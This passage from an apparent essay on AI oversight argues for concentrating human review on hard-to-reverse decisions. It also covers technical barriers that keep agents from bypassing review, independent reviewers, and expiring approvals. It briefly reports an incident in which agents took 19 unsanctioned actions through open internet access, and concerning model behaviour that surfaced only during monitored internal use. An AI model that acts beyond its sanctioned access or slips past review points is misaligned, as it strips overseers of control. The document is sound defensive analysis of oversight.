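Companies can also assign reviewers to the decisions where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. If a company's 50 reviewers check 10,000 changes in an eight-hour day, they have 2.4 minutes for each change. Suppose the company also makes ten decisions a week that could have very serious consequences, such as giving an agent access to a new network. If five reviewers worked only on those decisions, each decision would get 20 hours of review. The other 45 reviewers would have about 14 seconds less for each ordinary change, which would hardly affect their catch rate.

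In UK AISI's incident, carefully reviewing the decision to give agents open internet access could have prevented more than having a reviewer read thousands of separate commands. Such access had been standard practice, and all 19 unsanctioned actions depended on it. UK AISI admits that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It now requires somebody to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is building finer controls on what agents can reach.

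Concentrating review at chosen points works only if dangerous work has to pass through them. A thorough review of each decision to release a model would not prevent harm that an agent caused earlier, during testing. Each point therefore needs a technical barrier that keeps the agent from bypassing it, such as a network connection that stays closed until a person opens it.

A small group of reviewers is also easier to deceive or pressure than a large one. The maintainer of myNetwork had help from a stranger who happened to look. An AI company could get some of the same help by having several people, including some from outside the company, review a critical decision separately and letting any one of them delay it.

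Even a well-placed review can happen too early to reveal the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before using its agents more widely inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, and that a short review could hardly test long-running tasks. The institute recommends introducing models in stages, monitoring them live and requiring people to renew their authorisation regularly. When an approval expires, the company has to review the model again with more knowledge of it, and the agent loses its access if nobody renews the approval.
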